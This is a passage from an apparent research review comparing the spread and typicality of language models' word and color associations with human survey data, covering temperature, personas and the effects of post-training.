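Correlations need a slightly different ceiling. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses the correlation between two independent groups of raters as the highest that a noiseless model could be expected to reach. That is a little too low, because sampling noise affects both groups' averages but not such a model's predictions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) instead uses the square root of the data's reliability. This gives a ceiling of about 0.96 for the color ratings that Mukherjee and colleagues collected, which have a reliability of 0.93.

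The difference is larger when the human data are noisy. On one ideology measure in the survey study, two halves of the respondents correlated at only 0.35, while a model's predictions correlated with half of the respondents at 0.47. A perfect prediction would have reached about 0.59 (the square root of 0.35), so the model was still below the maximum.

Sampling noise also exaggerates differences between societies, as it did for Israel in the color survey, so a model could seem to understate cultural differences partly because of this noise. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) deals with this by splitting each society's respondents into two halves and keeping only the variation between societies that appears in both. Sampling noise made up about a fifth of the variance between societies in that survey.

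## Whether models reproduce the spread of human word associations

Rodriguez and colleagues directly tested whether models give as wide a range of associations as people do, and found that all three models gave fewer different answers than people at every temperature tried. Other researchers found a similarly narrow range in larger models, although networks built from models' associations resemble human ones in several ways. These researchers tested models released between 2023 and 2025, so their figures describe older systems.

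### Spread and typicality in three models

Rodriguez and colleagues used 490 randomly chosen cues from the English Small World of Words norms. They gave each cue 100 times to instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, and repeated this at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2.

People gave an average of 38.4 different first answers per cue. At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 14.5, Llama 6.8 and Qwen 1.4. Qwen never gave more than four different answers to any cue.

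These counts don't show whether the models' answers are ones that people give. To measure typicality, Rodriguez and colleagues calculated a standardized strength for each answer r to a cue c:

SS(c, r) = (S(c, r) − mean strength for c) ÷ (standard deviation of strengths for c)

Here S is associative strength among people. The mean and standard deviation cover every distinct answer people gave to the cue, and an answer nobody gave has a strength of zero. Standardizing makes cues comparable, because a strength of 10% is high for a cue with many weak associations and low for a cue with one dominant answer.

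The invented cue that illustrated the noise floor has 38 different answers from 100 people. The answers' mean strength is 2.6%, and the standard deviation is about 4.3 percentage points. The most common answer, given by 25 people, scores 5.3. An answer given by one person scores −0.4, and an answer nobody gave scores −0.6.

Rodriguez and colleagues then averaged the scores of all 100 answers to a cue, counting repeats. People's answers average 1.6 for the invented cue and averaged 1.67 over the real cues. A model that matched people perfectly would score the same as they do, so a higher score is also a mismatch. A model that always gave the most common answer to the invented cue would score 5.3.

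The table gives the number of different first answers per cue, with average typicality in brackets.

| | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 (1.62) | 14.5 (1.50) | 24.6 (0.97) | 33.8 (0.63) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 (2.07) | 6.8 (1.81) | 16.5 (1.41) | 27.5 (1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.1 (2.60) | 1.4 (2.56) | 1.8 (2.52) | 2.6 (2.47) |
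| People | 38.4 (1.67) | | | |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that Qwen behaves like one prototypical person who gives the most common associations. Qwen always answered *beach* with *sand*, which fits this conclusion, but its average score of 2.56 is only about half of what the most common answer to the invented cue would earn. For some cues, each of the three models averaged below zero, so its answers were less common among people than the average human answer. Qwen therefore usually gives the same answer each time, but often not the one that most people give.

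A model can also match people's average score without matching the spread of their answers. At a temperature of 0.3, Mistral scored 1.62, almost the same as people, but gave only 2.9 different answers per cue. Its scores varied about three times as much from cue to cue as people's did, so very typical answers to some cues offset unusual answers to others in the average.

### What raising the temperature costs

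Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied but less typical. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 2, the number of different answers Mistral gave per cue rose from 2.9 to 33.8, close to the human figure, while the typicality of its answers fell from 1.62 to 0.63. Higher temperatures bring in lower-ranked words, many of which people seldom or never give as answers.

Rodriguez and colleagues also averaged typicality with each different answer counted only once. People score zero on this measure by definition, and Mistral scored −0.34 at a temperature of 2. For the invented cue, a model would get about that score if it gave people's two or three most common answers and some 30 words that nobody gave. At this temperature, Mistral gave fewer different words per cue than people did, but more across all 490 cues (9,749 versus 9,175), because it repeated words across cues less often.

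Llama and Mistral show almost the same trade-off between the number of different answers and their typicality. Llama at temperature 1.5 and Mistral at temperature 1 both gave about 15 different answers per cue, with typicality of 1.41 and 1.50. At any one temperature, the two models therefore differ mostly in how much probability they give their top answers. Choosing a separate temperature for each model could remove most of this difference, but neither model comes close to combining 38.4 different answers with a typicality of 1.67 at any of the four settings.

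At a temperature of 2, Qwen's answers stayed typical but became hardly more varied. Qwen gave 2.6 answers per cue and scored 2.47 for typicality, while Mistral gave 2.9 and scored 1.62. Qwen, the larger model, evidently ranks human answers better near the top of its list, but it gives the top answer so much probability that sampling seldom reaches the rest.

### The LLM World of Words

Abramski and colleagues used a similar procedure to build a much larger dataset, the LLM World of Words, with over 3 million responses from Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt included a sample answer (*water*, *beach* and *sun* for *sea*), which may have steered the models towards associations like these.

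After cleaning, 11,545 cues remained. The table gives the number of different words across all responses and compares the association networks without links based on a single response. The figures for links cover only words that appear in both the human network and the model's.

| | Different words | Human links missing from the model | Model links missing from people | Correlation with reaction times |
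|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | – | – | −0.626 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 69% | 51% | −0.615 |
| Llama | 105,367 | 70% | 81% | −0.614 |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 84% | 24% | −0.662 |

Llama used nearly as many different words as people, but 81% of its links were ones people did not make. Haiku made few such links but missed most of the links people made. Rodriguez and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared temperatures instead of models.

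Some of the variety in Llama's and Mistral's responses is also nonsense. Abramski and colleagues left responses such as *printassociatedwordsinputword* in their dataset because no simple rule would remove them all. Mistral often answered *input* or *output*, even to cues such as *flower*, apparently repeating words from the prompt.

The missing human links are harder to interpret because Abramski and colleagues did not compare two groups of people. A link that 2% of people make has a 40% chance of appearing fewer than twice in another sample of 100 people, and would then be missing from that network too. So a second human sample would also lack many of the links, though probably not 84% of them.

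The last column comes from the priming test, in which Abramski and colleagues simulated activation spreading from one word to another. They used 50 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime. More activation should go with shorter human reaction times, so a good network has a strong negative correlation between the two.

All four networks did about equally well. Haiku's correlation was the strongest, even though it used about an eighth as many different words as people did. Its small lead over the human network could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 word pairs.

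It is also unclear how much the differences between the models come from their settings. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the published code gives no temperature and that the researchers did not supply it when asked. Rodriguez and colleagues' own trials suggested that it was probably not 1. In their experiment, Llama gave fewer different answers than Mistral at every temperature, but in the LLM World of Words, Llama used two and a half times as many different words as Mistral. Abramski and colleagues used compressed versions of the models, which may also have contributed to the differences.

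The dataset remains in use despite these problems. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (November 2026) uses all three sets of responses. The newest model in them had been released two years earlier.

### Giving each call a different person

Some researchers have given the model a different persona for each call. *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms*, a forerunner to the LLM World of Words by Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues, compared Mistral-7B's answers with and without the profiles of the real participants who had answered each cue. Across all cues, Mistral gave 23,438 different first answers without profiles and 20,482 with them, while people gave 64,824.

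Mistral left more blanks when it had profiles, but this can't easily explain the whole drop in the number of different answers, which fell by 13% while the number of usable first answers fell by 6%. People's most common response to *man* was *woman*, which was not among Mistral's top ten with or without profiles. Mistral's top answers to *man* included *human*, *male* and *shirt* without profiles, and *car*, *work* and *job* with them. The answers were more stereotyped with profiles, even though the simulated people were more varied.

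Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, used the same approach with two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They matched each of 1,061,729 responses by native English speakers with one call to each model. In each prompt, they gave the participant's age, gender, education, dialect and location and asked for three associations.

The models' answers still had much less spread than people's. Average entropy per cue was 2.86 bits lower for GPT-4o and 2.91 bits lower for Llama. A difference of 2.86 bits is like having one-seventh as many equally common answers. Unequal sample sizes cannot explain the gap, because each model answered each cue as many times as people had. A low temperature may explain some of Llama's gap, since Xiao and colleagues ran it at its default of 0.6, but they ran GPT-4o at 1.

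Xiao and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the models' answers from people's, which was 11.09 for GPT-4o and 12.46 for Llama. Because this measure is sensitive to missing answers, the figures are mainly useful for ranking the two models.

The personas did little to reproduce differences in spread between groups. Responses from people with a bachelor's degree had 0.311 bits more entropy than responses from people who had finished only high school. The difference was 0.046 bits for GPT-4o and not significant for Llama. Responses from people with a bachelor's degree also had higher entropy than responses from those with a master's, but neither model reproduced this difference. The models were closer to the human pattern for gender.

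Some of the human differences might come from group size, since small samples make entropy look too low. This distortion would be weaker for the models because they gave so few different answers. A fairer test would use equal numbers from each education level.

### Sensitive topics and other languages

A model's overall score can hide differences between topics. Wulff, Hussain and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with the English Small World of Words data in *Evaluating language model alignment with free associations*. They found poor agreement on controversial topics such as religion and nationality, and uneven agreement with different demographic groups, including men and women. They published these results in a short abstract without numbers, so the size of the differences is unknown.

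Safety training might contribute to poor agreement on sensitive subjects. Xiao and colleagues found that *sex* was more prominent in people's responses than in the models', and suggest that developers' controls on vulgar content may be one reason. They think such controls explain only a small part of the overall difference. People also disagree with each other about religion and nationality, so a model that gives one or two answers per cue would match their responses poorly even without such controls.

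Vintar and Javoršek asked models for three associations with each of 40 emotional Slovene words, half positive and half negative. Overlap with human answers was 23.33% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18.33% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 14.17% for GaMS-9B, a model with extra training in Slovene. They note that overlap between people is usually no higher than 40%.

Each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 120, which suggests that each model answered each cue once, with three words. If so, the overlaps are 28, 22 and 17 answers. The difference between Claude and Llama could then easily be due to chance, and the experiment cannot measure how much a model's answers vary between calls.

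The models left out some kinds of association that people made. For *nevaren* (dangerous), the models gave near-synonyms such as *risky* and *hazardous*, while people also said *man* and *dog*. Vintar and Javoršek report that the models almost never gave opposites, which are common in human answers. This may be why the models' responses to negative words were more negative than people's, averaging 0.25 to 0.29 on a pleasantness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for people.

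The models' unusual answers also differed from people's. Claude answered *poraz* (defeat) with an invented word meaning "non-victory", whereas people made rhymes and referred to films and songs. In English, *What is the Value of Human Word Associations* (2025), from the National University of Singapore, gives the example of *Spongebob*, the cartoon character who lives in a pineapple, as a response to *pineapple*. Such answers are rare but make sense to many people, unlike most of the rare words Mistral produces at a high temperature.

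For Mandarin, the ranked lists that Dai and colleagues scored do not measure spread.

### Why the structure can match when the answers do not

Defenders of the shared-meaning view can point to how well the models capture relationships between words. Xiao and colleagues used the paths of associations connecting two words to calculate how related they are, then compared the results with people's direct judgments of similarity. On three standard sets of word pairs, the correlations were 0.80, 0.77 and 0.66 for the human associations and 0.79, 0.77 and 0.67 for GPT-4o's. The most common associations alone seem to be enough to predict these judgments about as well as the human associations do.

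Rodriguez and colleagues found that people and models both tend to answer rare words with more common ones and abstract words with more concrete ones. The models differed from people only slightly, but always towards more common vocabulary. People's distinct answers were on average about as frequent in Wikipedia as the cue, while Qwen's were nearly five times as frequent.

Agreement on the most typical answer is weaker evidence of a match. In *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better*, Song, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave models a cue and three candidate words: the most common human association, one that only one person had given, and a random word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 mostly chose the most common association. Much older programs that represent each word as a fixed list of numbers also did well, often choosing it at least 80% of the time.

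On the variation view, the scoring discards the human variation that matters. For the cue *accept*, Song and colleagues counted *receive* as correct but treated *love*, which one person had given, as an error, just like the random word *souls*. They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.01, which removes nearly all variation between calls. They suggest that comparing the distribution of a model's choices over typical and unusual human responses might be more informative.

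Measures of a network's overall shape are even less sensitive to differences in answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared networks of human word associations with networks from Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the networks were small worlds, meaning that a word's neighbors tend to be connected to each other and any two words are only a few steps apart. But fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human and the model networks, and the human data covered the widest vocabulary despite containing the fewest responses.

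Aeschbach and colleagues found that human networks have much the same shape in German and Mandarin, so a model's network could have that shape without reproducing English speakers' associations in particular.

Xiao and colleagues did find some differences between the human and model networks. A word's neighbors were more densely connected to each other in both models' networks than in the human one. They also counted how often each word occurred as a response to any cue, which predicts how quickly people recognize it. The correlation with recognition speed was 0.54 for counts from people, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Llama. So the match is incomplete even on the shared-meaning view, which doesn't require models to reproduce rare answers.

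### Whether size causes the narrowing

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models give more uniform answers. If so, today's leading models may give even less varied answers than the three they tested. But those three also differed in developer and training, and comparing the two smaller ones casts doubt on size as the main cause. Mistral has 7 billion parameters and Llama has 8 billion, yet Mistral gave twice as many different answers at a temperature of 1. Something other than size must explain most of that difference, and it could also explain why Qwen, the largest model, varied least. Another possible factor is that Rodriguez and colleagues used a compressed version of Qwen.

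To separate these causes, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one respect, such as several sizes of Qwen with the same post-training. Schiekiera and colleagues released data that could also help, with associations from eight instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a later version of Mistral-7B. If the small Qwen model also gives far fewer different answers than the other two, the way Alibaba trains its models is a more likely cause than size.

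Size might still affect typicality. Qwen's favored answers were more typical than those of the smaller models, and the answers of the smallest of the three models in the Slovene test overlapped least with people's. A larger model may learn more accurately which associations are common, while its training determines how much probability it gives the less common ones.

Further training can bring even a small model's word associations much closer to people's. De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on individual participants' responses from the English norms. They tested it on cues it had not seen and on new, unpublished human data. People's strongest association typically ranked first among the trained model's answers, compared with third for the original model.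 The trained model's distribution of answers to each cue matched people's almost as well as another human sample's would.

De Deyne and colleagues chose the temperature that matched the diversity of human answers, so the match in diversity is not a finding. More importantly, the answers remained human-like at that level of diversity, unlike those of the untrained Llama tested by Rodriguez and colleagues. A model with 8 billion parameters can therefore represent much of the human distribution, at least after training on the kind of data used to test it.

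## Whether models reproduce human color associations

Free association lets people answer with any word, so comparisons with models depend heavily on rare answers and on the rules for matching them. A color survey with a fixed list of answers avoids both problems. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara, 2024) used such a survey to compare six OpenAI models with 12,369 people in Japan. Newer models picked people's most popular word more often than older models did, but their answers were also more concentrated.

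The newest model they tested, GPT-4o, was released in May 2024, so these results are dated. In June 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues still listed a systematic survey of color associations in leading models, such as Claude and Gemini, as future work.

### A Japanese survey of 17 colors

A survey company recruited people to reflect Japan's population by gender, age and region. Participants saw a color and chose the word they associated with it from a list of ten. There were 17 colors and eight lists (taste, impression, emotion, field, scenery, product, landscape and rhythm), for a total of 136 questions. Each question went to 4,123 people, compared with about 100 per country in the 30-nation survey. With that many people and only ten options, the noise floor is at most about 0.02 in total variation distance, a tenth of the estimate for the invented word cue. But two designers on the research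 team chose the words, so the survey cannot record any association they left out.

Fukushima and colleagues put the same questions to the models in Japanese. They asked each question 100 times, shuffling the ten options each time, and gave the color either as an image or as three numbers for its red, green and blue components. They calculated how often each model chose the word people chose most often. Random guessing would match that word 10% of the time.

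| Model | Color given as | Median accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | image | 16–70% |
| GPT-4o | numbers | 20.5–51.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023, vision version | image | 4–40% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | numbers | 3.5–24% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | numbers | 4.5–39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | numbers | 2.5–21% |
| davinci-002 (GPT-3) | numbers | 3–10.1% |

GPT-4o had the highest median accuracy, about 50% with images and about 40% with numbers. The earlier GPT-4 models reached only about 20%. The intervals are wide, probably because a model often gave the same word in nearly all 100 trials of a question. Its accuracy on that question was then close to 0% or 100%, so the median can jump when a few questions change.

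GPT-4o did well on taste and poorly on impressions. People called many colors *old-fashioned*, including burgundy and violet, but the models rarely did. People most often associated blue with *sad*, but no model gave that as its top answer. All the models did badly on purple, light purple, blue and greyish blue.

Some correct answers had little to do with the color. Three of the models chose *light* (in the sense of nimble) as the rhythm of most colors. *Light* was also people's top answer for orange, blue, green and yellow, so a model that always chose it would be right for four of the 17 colors, or 24%.

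### Why a perfect match would score below 50%

People's answers had a median entropy of about 1.9 nats, equivalent to nearly seven equally common answers. The maximum for ten options is 2.30 nats (ln 10). At the median entropy, the most popular word can account for at most about 45% of answers. A model that gave each answer as often as people do would therefore have a median accuracy of at most about 45%.

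GPT-4o's median of about 50% is above that limit, although the estimate is very uncertain. A model that always chose the most popular word would score 100%, but on a typical question it would miss the answers that more than half the participants gave. High accuracy therefore fits the shared-meaning view better than the variation view.

When people named a taste they connect with red, *spicy* was the most common answer, and *sweet* was also common. GPT-3.5 and two of the GPT-4 models divided their answers between the two words, while GPT-4o chose *spicy* every time. GPT-4o therefore has a perfect accuracy score on this question, but it missed the variation in people's answers that the older models reflected.

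### What shuffling measures at temperature zero

Fukushima and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of zero, so each prompt returned the model's most probable answer. Only the order of the options changed between the 100 trials. The entropy of a model's answers therefore measures how much its top choice depended on that order, not how varied its answers would be if a researcher sampled them.

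Suppose that a model associates red with *spicy* with a probability of 0.5, *sweet* with 0.4 and *sour* with 0.1, regardless of the order in which the options are listed. Sampling it at a temperature of 1 gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. At a temperature of zero, it always picks *spicy* and the entropy is zero. If it instead picked *sweet* whenever that option was listed first, which happens in a tenth of the shuffles, the entropy at temperature zero would rise to 0.33. A model that ignored the color and always picked the first option would have an entropy of 2.30, higher than people's, even though only the shuffling was random.

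Fukushima and colleagues argue that shuffling still shows how sharply a model concentrates its probability, because a model with two equally probable answers will pick the one listed first. But exact ties are probably rare, and changing the order can change the probabilities. The researchers also accept that the temperature setting explains why the models' entropy was lower than people's.

The setting was the same for all the models, so it cannot explain why entropy fell from older models to newer ones. The newer models may have had more concentrated probabilities, or they may have been less affected by the order of the options. To find out, a researcher could read the probabilities of the ten options directly and average them over many orders. Repeated sampling would also work, as in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025), where models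 named each color 100 times at their default temperatures.

Top-answer accuracy is less sensitive to this problem. In preliminary trials, Fukushima and colleagues found that changing the temperature made little difference to which answer was most common.

### High entropy without a match

The oldest of the six models, davinci-002, had the highest median entropy, though still lower than people's. The spread of its answers was therefore the most human-like, but it chose people's favorite word no more often than it would have by guessing.

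Davinci-002's answers depended little on the color. It tended to choose *sweet* as the taste of any color, *countryside* as the scenery for most of them, and *night* or *evening* as the landscape. Fukushima and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's weaker Japanese may be one reason for its poor results.

They also measured which colors each model treated as similar. For every pair of colors, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers for the two colors, then correlated each model's results with people's. The correlation was about 0.7 for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models but 0.32 for davinci-002. The newer models thus distinguished colors much as people did, even where they associated those colors with different words.

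Entropy cannot detect either kind of failure. A model that chose all ten words equally often would have higher entropy than people but an accuracy of only 10%. Davinci-002's answers did not vary in the way people's do, so the fall in entropy after it is not evidence that newer models lost human variety. This matters for studies of post-training, such as Murthy and colleagues' test of preference-tuned models using colors for 199 words.

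### GPT-4's ratings of 71 colors

Mukherjee and colleagues tested finer shades and asked for a rating instead of a choice. The human ratings came from 720 students at an American university, who each rated five of the 70 concepts.

For each concept, they correlated GPT-4's ratings of the 71 colors with the students' average ratings. When GPT-4 received colors as hexadecimal codes (such as #FFFFFF for white), the mean correlation was between 0.70 and 0.73, depending on the prompt. A version that accepts images reached 0.76 with color patches and 0.80 with patches and codes together. All of these are lower than the correlation of 0.93 between the ratings of two halves of the students.

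Correlations for individual concepts differed widely from the mean, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 with the simplest prompt. GPT-4 did well on *lion*, *peach* and *love*, and poorly on *bird*, *shoes* and *greed*. It did better on concepts with high specificity, meaning those whose associations concentrate on a few colors. *Carrot*, for example, goes strongly with orange, while *bird* goes moderately with many colors. Once Mukherjee and colleagues accounted for specificity, whether a concept was concrete or abstract made no significant difference.

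Students' average ratings were also less reliable for concepts with low specificity, which partly explains GPT-4's poor results on these concepts. But GPT-4 made some clear errors too. For example, when it was given only color patches, it rated the association between *beside* and every color as zero.

The model ratings were good enough for practical use. Mukherjee and colleagues used them to choose colors for unlabeled bar charts, then asked 93 students to match four words to the four bars. The students were right 81% of the time, compared with 66% in an earlier experiment that used colors chosen from human ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that online participants in the earlier experiment may have been less attentive because it took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The result still supports the shared-meaning view.

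### What the averages leave out

The concepts GPT-4 does worst on are also among those that might reveal the most about disagreement between people. *Shirt* could have flat average ratings because everyone thinks a shirt can be any color, or because one student thinks of white shirts, another of blue ones and a third of a red football shirt. GPT-4 could match the averages perfectly in either case, and the correlation would not show whether it had learned which explanation was true.

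An average does limit how much people can disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the mean rating is μ, then:

variance ≤ μ(1 − μ)

A color with a mean of 0.1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.3, because most people must have given it low ratings. A color with a mean of 0.5 can have any standard deviation from 0 to 0.5. A model that has learned only the mean ratings can therefore predict that people will mostly agree about colors with very low or very high means, but not how much they disagree about the colors in between.

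A direct test would compare the standard deviation of people's ratings with that of a model's ratings, for many color-concept pairs with similar means. Mukherjee and colleagues collected some suitable model data. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4 rated each pair ten times at a temperature of 1, but they used only the average. Even a good match would satisfy only the weaker form of the variation view.

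### Choosing a color for a word

Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, compared models' color choices with those of individual people instead of average ratings. They asked 325 people, mostly young Spanish speakers, to pick a color from the 480 on a party game's board for each of 15 words from a list of 100. They then tested 162 CLIP-type models, which score how well a picture fits a text but cannot write answers. For each word, they ranked the 480 colors by the model's score.

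For each word, the researchers calculated a region that should contain about 95% of people's choices and checked whether the model's top color fell inside it. They tested each person the same way, using a region calculated from everyone else's choices. For plants, people's choices fell outside the region 13% of the time, compared with 3% for SigLIP, one family of models. This means only that the SigLIP models' choices were more typical than people's.

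Another test compared the center of each model's five top-ranked colors with the center of people's choices. Failure rates were often between 40% and 70%. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that the models miss people's secondary associations. The test doesn't establish this, because it compares only the centers of the two groups of colors, not their spread. The five top-ranked colors also aren't a sample of answers, and may be neighboring shades.

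The models' errors show that a model's uncertainty need not resemble disagreement among people. For several words, including *apple*, *toad* and *rage*, the models' most frequent choice was the same shade of blue. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues interpret this shade as a default for words that a model cannot connect with a color. People's choices tend to scatter when they are unsure about a color, so a model that falls back on one shade gives its least varied answers for words on which people may disagree most.

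### Color codes and seen colors

Participants in these studies saw colors on a screen, while many of the models received numerical color codes. These codes can carry a lot of information, because web pages often place them near text about what they depict. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of colors. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 when it received hexadecimal codes, 0.79 with color names and 0.77 with images. GPT-4 might have done well on codes by calculating the distance between the numbers, but it couldn't do this with color names, which worked nearly as well.

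Images may help more with associations, though the evidence is mixed. With patches, GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.76, which was not significantly better than its best result with codes. Only combining patches and codes gave a significant improvement over that result. GPT-4o's advantage with images in the Japanese survey is also uncertain because the intervals overlap. Among small open models, Qwen-3 reached a mean correlation of 0.39 with codes, and a version of the same size that accepts images reached 0.50. An image of a plain patch repeats the same three numbers for every pixel, so any advantage must come from how the model learned to use images, not from extra information about the color.

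Seeing color may matter less to people's color associations than one would expect. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study in which colorblind and color-seeing adults had very similar associations. GPT's associations were consistent but differed considerably from those of both groups.

A model that fails to connect a color code for blue with *sad* may not have learned that people find blue sad, or it may not have recognized the code as blue. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 used *turquoise* as the main name for 46 of 330 color samples, compared with 15 for people. It also named colors less accurately when they replaced hexadecimal codes with another standard notation. A researcher can check whether the model recognizes each code by asking it to name the color before asking what the color brings to mind.

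People's answers also vary with their screens and eyesight. Participants used their own screens, which show the same color slightly differently, and Fukushima and colleagues did not test for color blindness. A model receives the same color code every time, so even one that had learned people's associations perfectly might give slightly less varied answers. The effect is probably small. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that leaving out nine colorblind participants changed agreement only a little, and they argue that differences between screens shift the shade people see but not the basic color.

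## What post-training changes

The six OpenAI models in the Japanese color survey differed in age and training data as well as in post-training, so comparing them can't show how post-training affects how much a model's answers vary. Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. Murthy and colleagues did this with word-color associations and found that preference tuning tends to make a model's simulated people more alike. But nearly all their comparisons start from models that already had instruction tuning. The evidence about base models comes mostly from surveys, random choices and one-word answers.

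### Two color choices per person

The human data come from an experiment in which people in the United States saw 199 words, including *chalk* and *obligation*, and clicked on the one of 88 colors they most associated with each. They did this twice for every word. Murthy and colleagues instead asked language models for a color code, using 150 simulated people who each answered twice per word.

Their score uses distances in CIELAB, a color space in which equal distances look about equally large to people. For each word, I is the distance between one person's two choices, and P is the average distance between the choices of different people. The score is:

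score = average over people of |I − P| ÷ √2

Suppose a person's two choices for *optimism* are 20 units apart (I), while different people's choices are 45 units apart on average (P). That person contributes (45 − 20) ÷ √2, or about 17.7, to the score. The score is high when people's associations are stable but differ from one another's, because I is then much smaller than P. The human average over all the words was 15.82, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 22 units between P and I.

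A high score doesn't prove that individuals differ, however, because the formula takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging. Suppose every simulated person picks red or blue at random, and the two colors are 100 units apart. Different people's choices are then 50 units apart on average. Each person's own two choices are either 0 or 100 units apart, and both distances differ from that average by 50. The score is about 35, more than twice the human value, even though everyone chooses in the same way. A fall in the score could therefore mean that simulated people have become more alike, or only that their answers vary less overall.

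Murthy and colleagues also plotted the two distances against each other, which avoids this problem. One person's two choices generally differed less than the choices of two different people. For the people simulated by the models, the two distances were nearly equal in every condition.

### The effect of preference tuning

No model came close to the human score. Preference-tuned models scored about the same as their partners or lower, except for the Gemma models when Murthy and colleagues varied the temperature. In a regression that allowed for differences between model families, preference tuning had a coefficient of −0.495 (p < 0.001). If that is in the same units as the score, which Murthy and colleagues do not specify, the effect is about 3% of the human value, much smaller than the gap between models and people.

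The test had five pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters:

| "Non-aligned" model | Its earlier post-training | Preference-tuned partner | In the color results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | instruction and reinforcement learning | Starling | both |
| Mistral-Instruct | instruction | Zephyr-Mistral | both |
| Gemma-Instruct | instruction | Zephyr-Gemma | both |
| Tulu 2 | instruction | Tulu 2 DPO | partner only |
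| Llama 2 | none | Llama 2 Chat | partner only |

Llama 2 was the only true base model. Murthy and colleagues dropped it and Tulu 2 from the color results because at least 70% of the two models' answers contained no valid color code. The remaining pairs compare preference-tuned models with models that already had other post-training, so they cannot show whether a base model would be closer to people. In the Mistral and Gemma pairs, different companies also made the two versions from the same base, so differences in instruction data may explain part of the effect.

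Murthy and colleagues tried several ways of making the simulated people differ. Some prompts began with a persona that had a race, gender, hometown, age and occupation. Others began with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, either intact or with its words scrambled. Changing the prompt raised the score more than raising the temperature did (coefficients of 0.294 and 0.093). But both the intact and scrambled sentences raised it more than the personas did. If personas produced distinct individuals, they should have raised the score more than scrambled text did.

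The scrambled sentences may have worked mainly by adding noise, which can raise the score the formula gives. They also led to more invalid answers. High temperatures had a similar drawback in word association, where Rodriguez and colleagues found that they made answers more varied but less typical.

### Animals and politicians

In their second task, Murthy and colleagues asked which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. One set of questions was about animals and another about American politicians. A statistical model grouped people who gave similar patterns of answers about a word and estimated the probability that there was more than one group. For the human participants, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

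Most models had lower probabilities than people, and preference tuning reduced them by a further 0.079. A few models without preference tuning reached the human level. Models generally showed no more variety for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues suggest this may be because developers pay particular attention to political subjects in preference tuning. Llama 2 again gave too many invalid answers, so this task has no results for a base model either.

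Two randomly chosen people agreed on about half of these questions, and two simulated people agreed about as often or less. Unlike human disagreement, however, the simulated disagreement didn't form consistent groups. A researcher who measured only how often simulated people disagreed would have thought the models matched people well.

### Base models in opinion surveys

Sorensen and colleagues included true base models when they tested their hypothesis that post-training reduces distributional pluralism. They used opinion questions from surveys in many countries and a 120-item personality questionnaire. For each question, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between a model's probabilities and people's answers, averaged over five prompts.

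| Model family | Americans' opinions: before | Americans' opinions: after | Personality: before | Personality: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Tulu version) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The distances for Japanese and German opinions also rose after post-training in every family. Still, the base models were not close to people. Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart, and every base model was further than that from American answers.

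The only exception to the pattern is GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 models, so Sorensen and colleagues compared davinci-002 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they couldn't confirm that GPT-3.5 Turbo was built on davinci-002. Davinci-002 is also the model whose color associations had high entropy but depended little on the color.

A larger comparison of newer models gave the same result. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, most of them of human answers. The post-trained model was further from the target distribution than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. On the international opinion questions, for example, Gemma's Jensen–Shannon divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270 after post-training.

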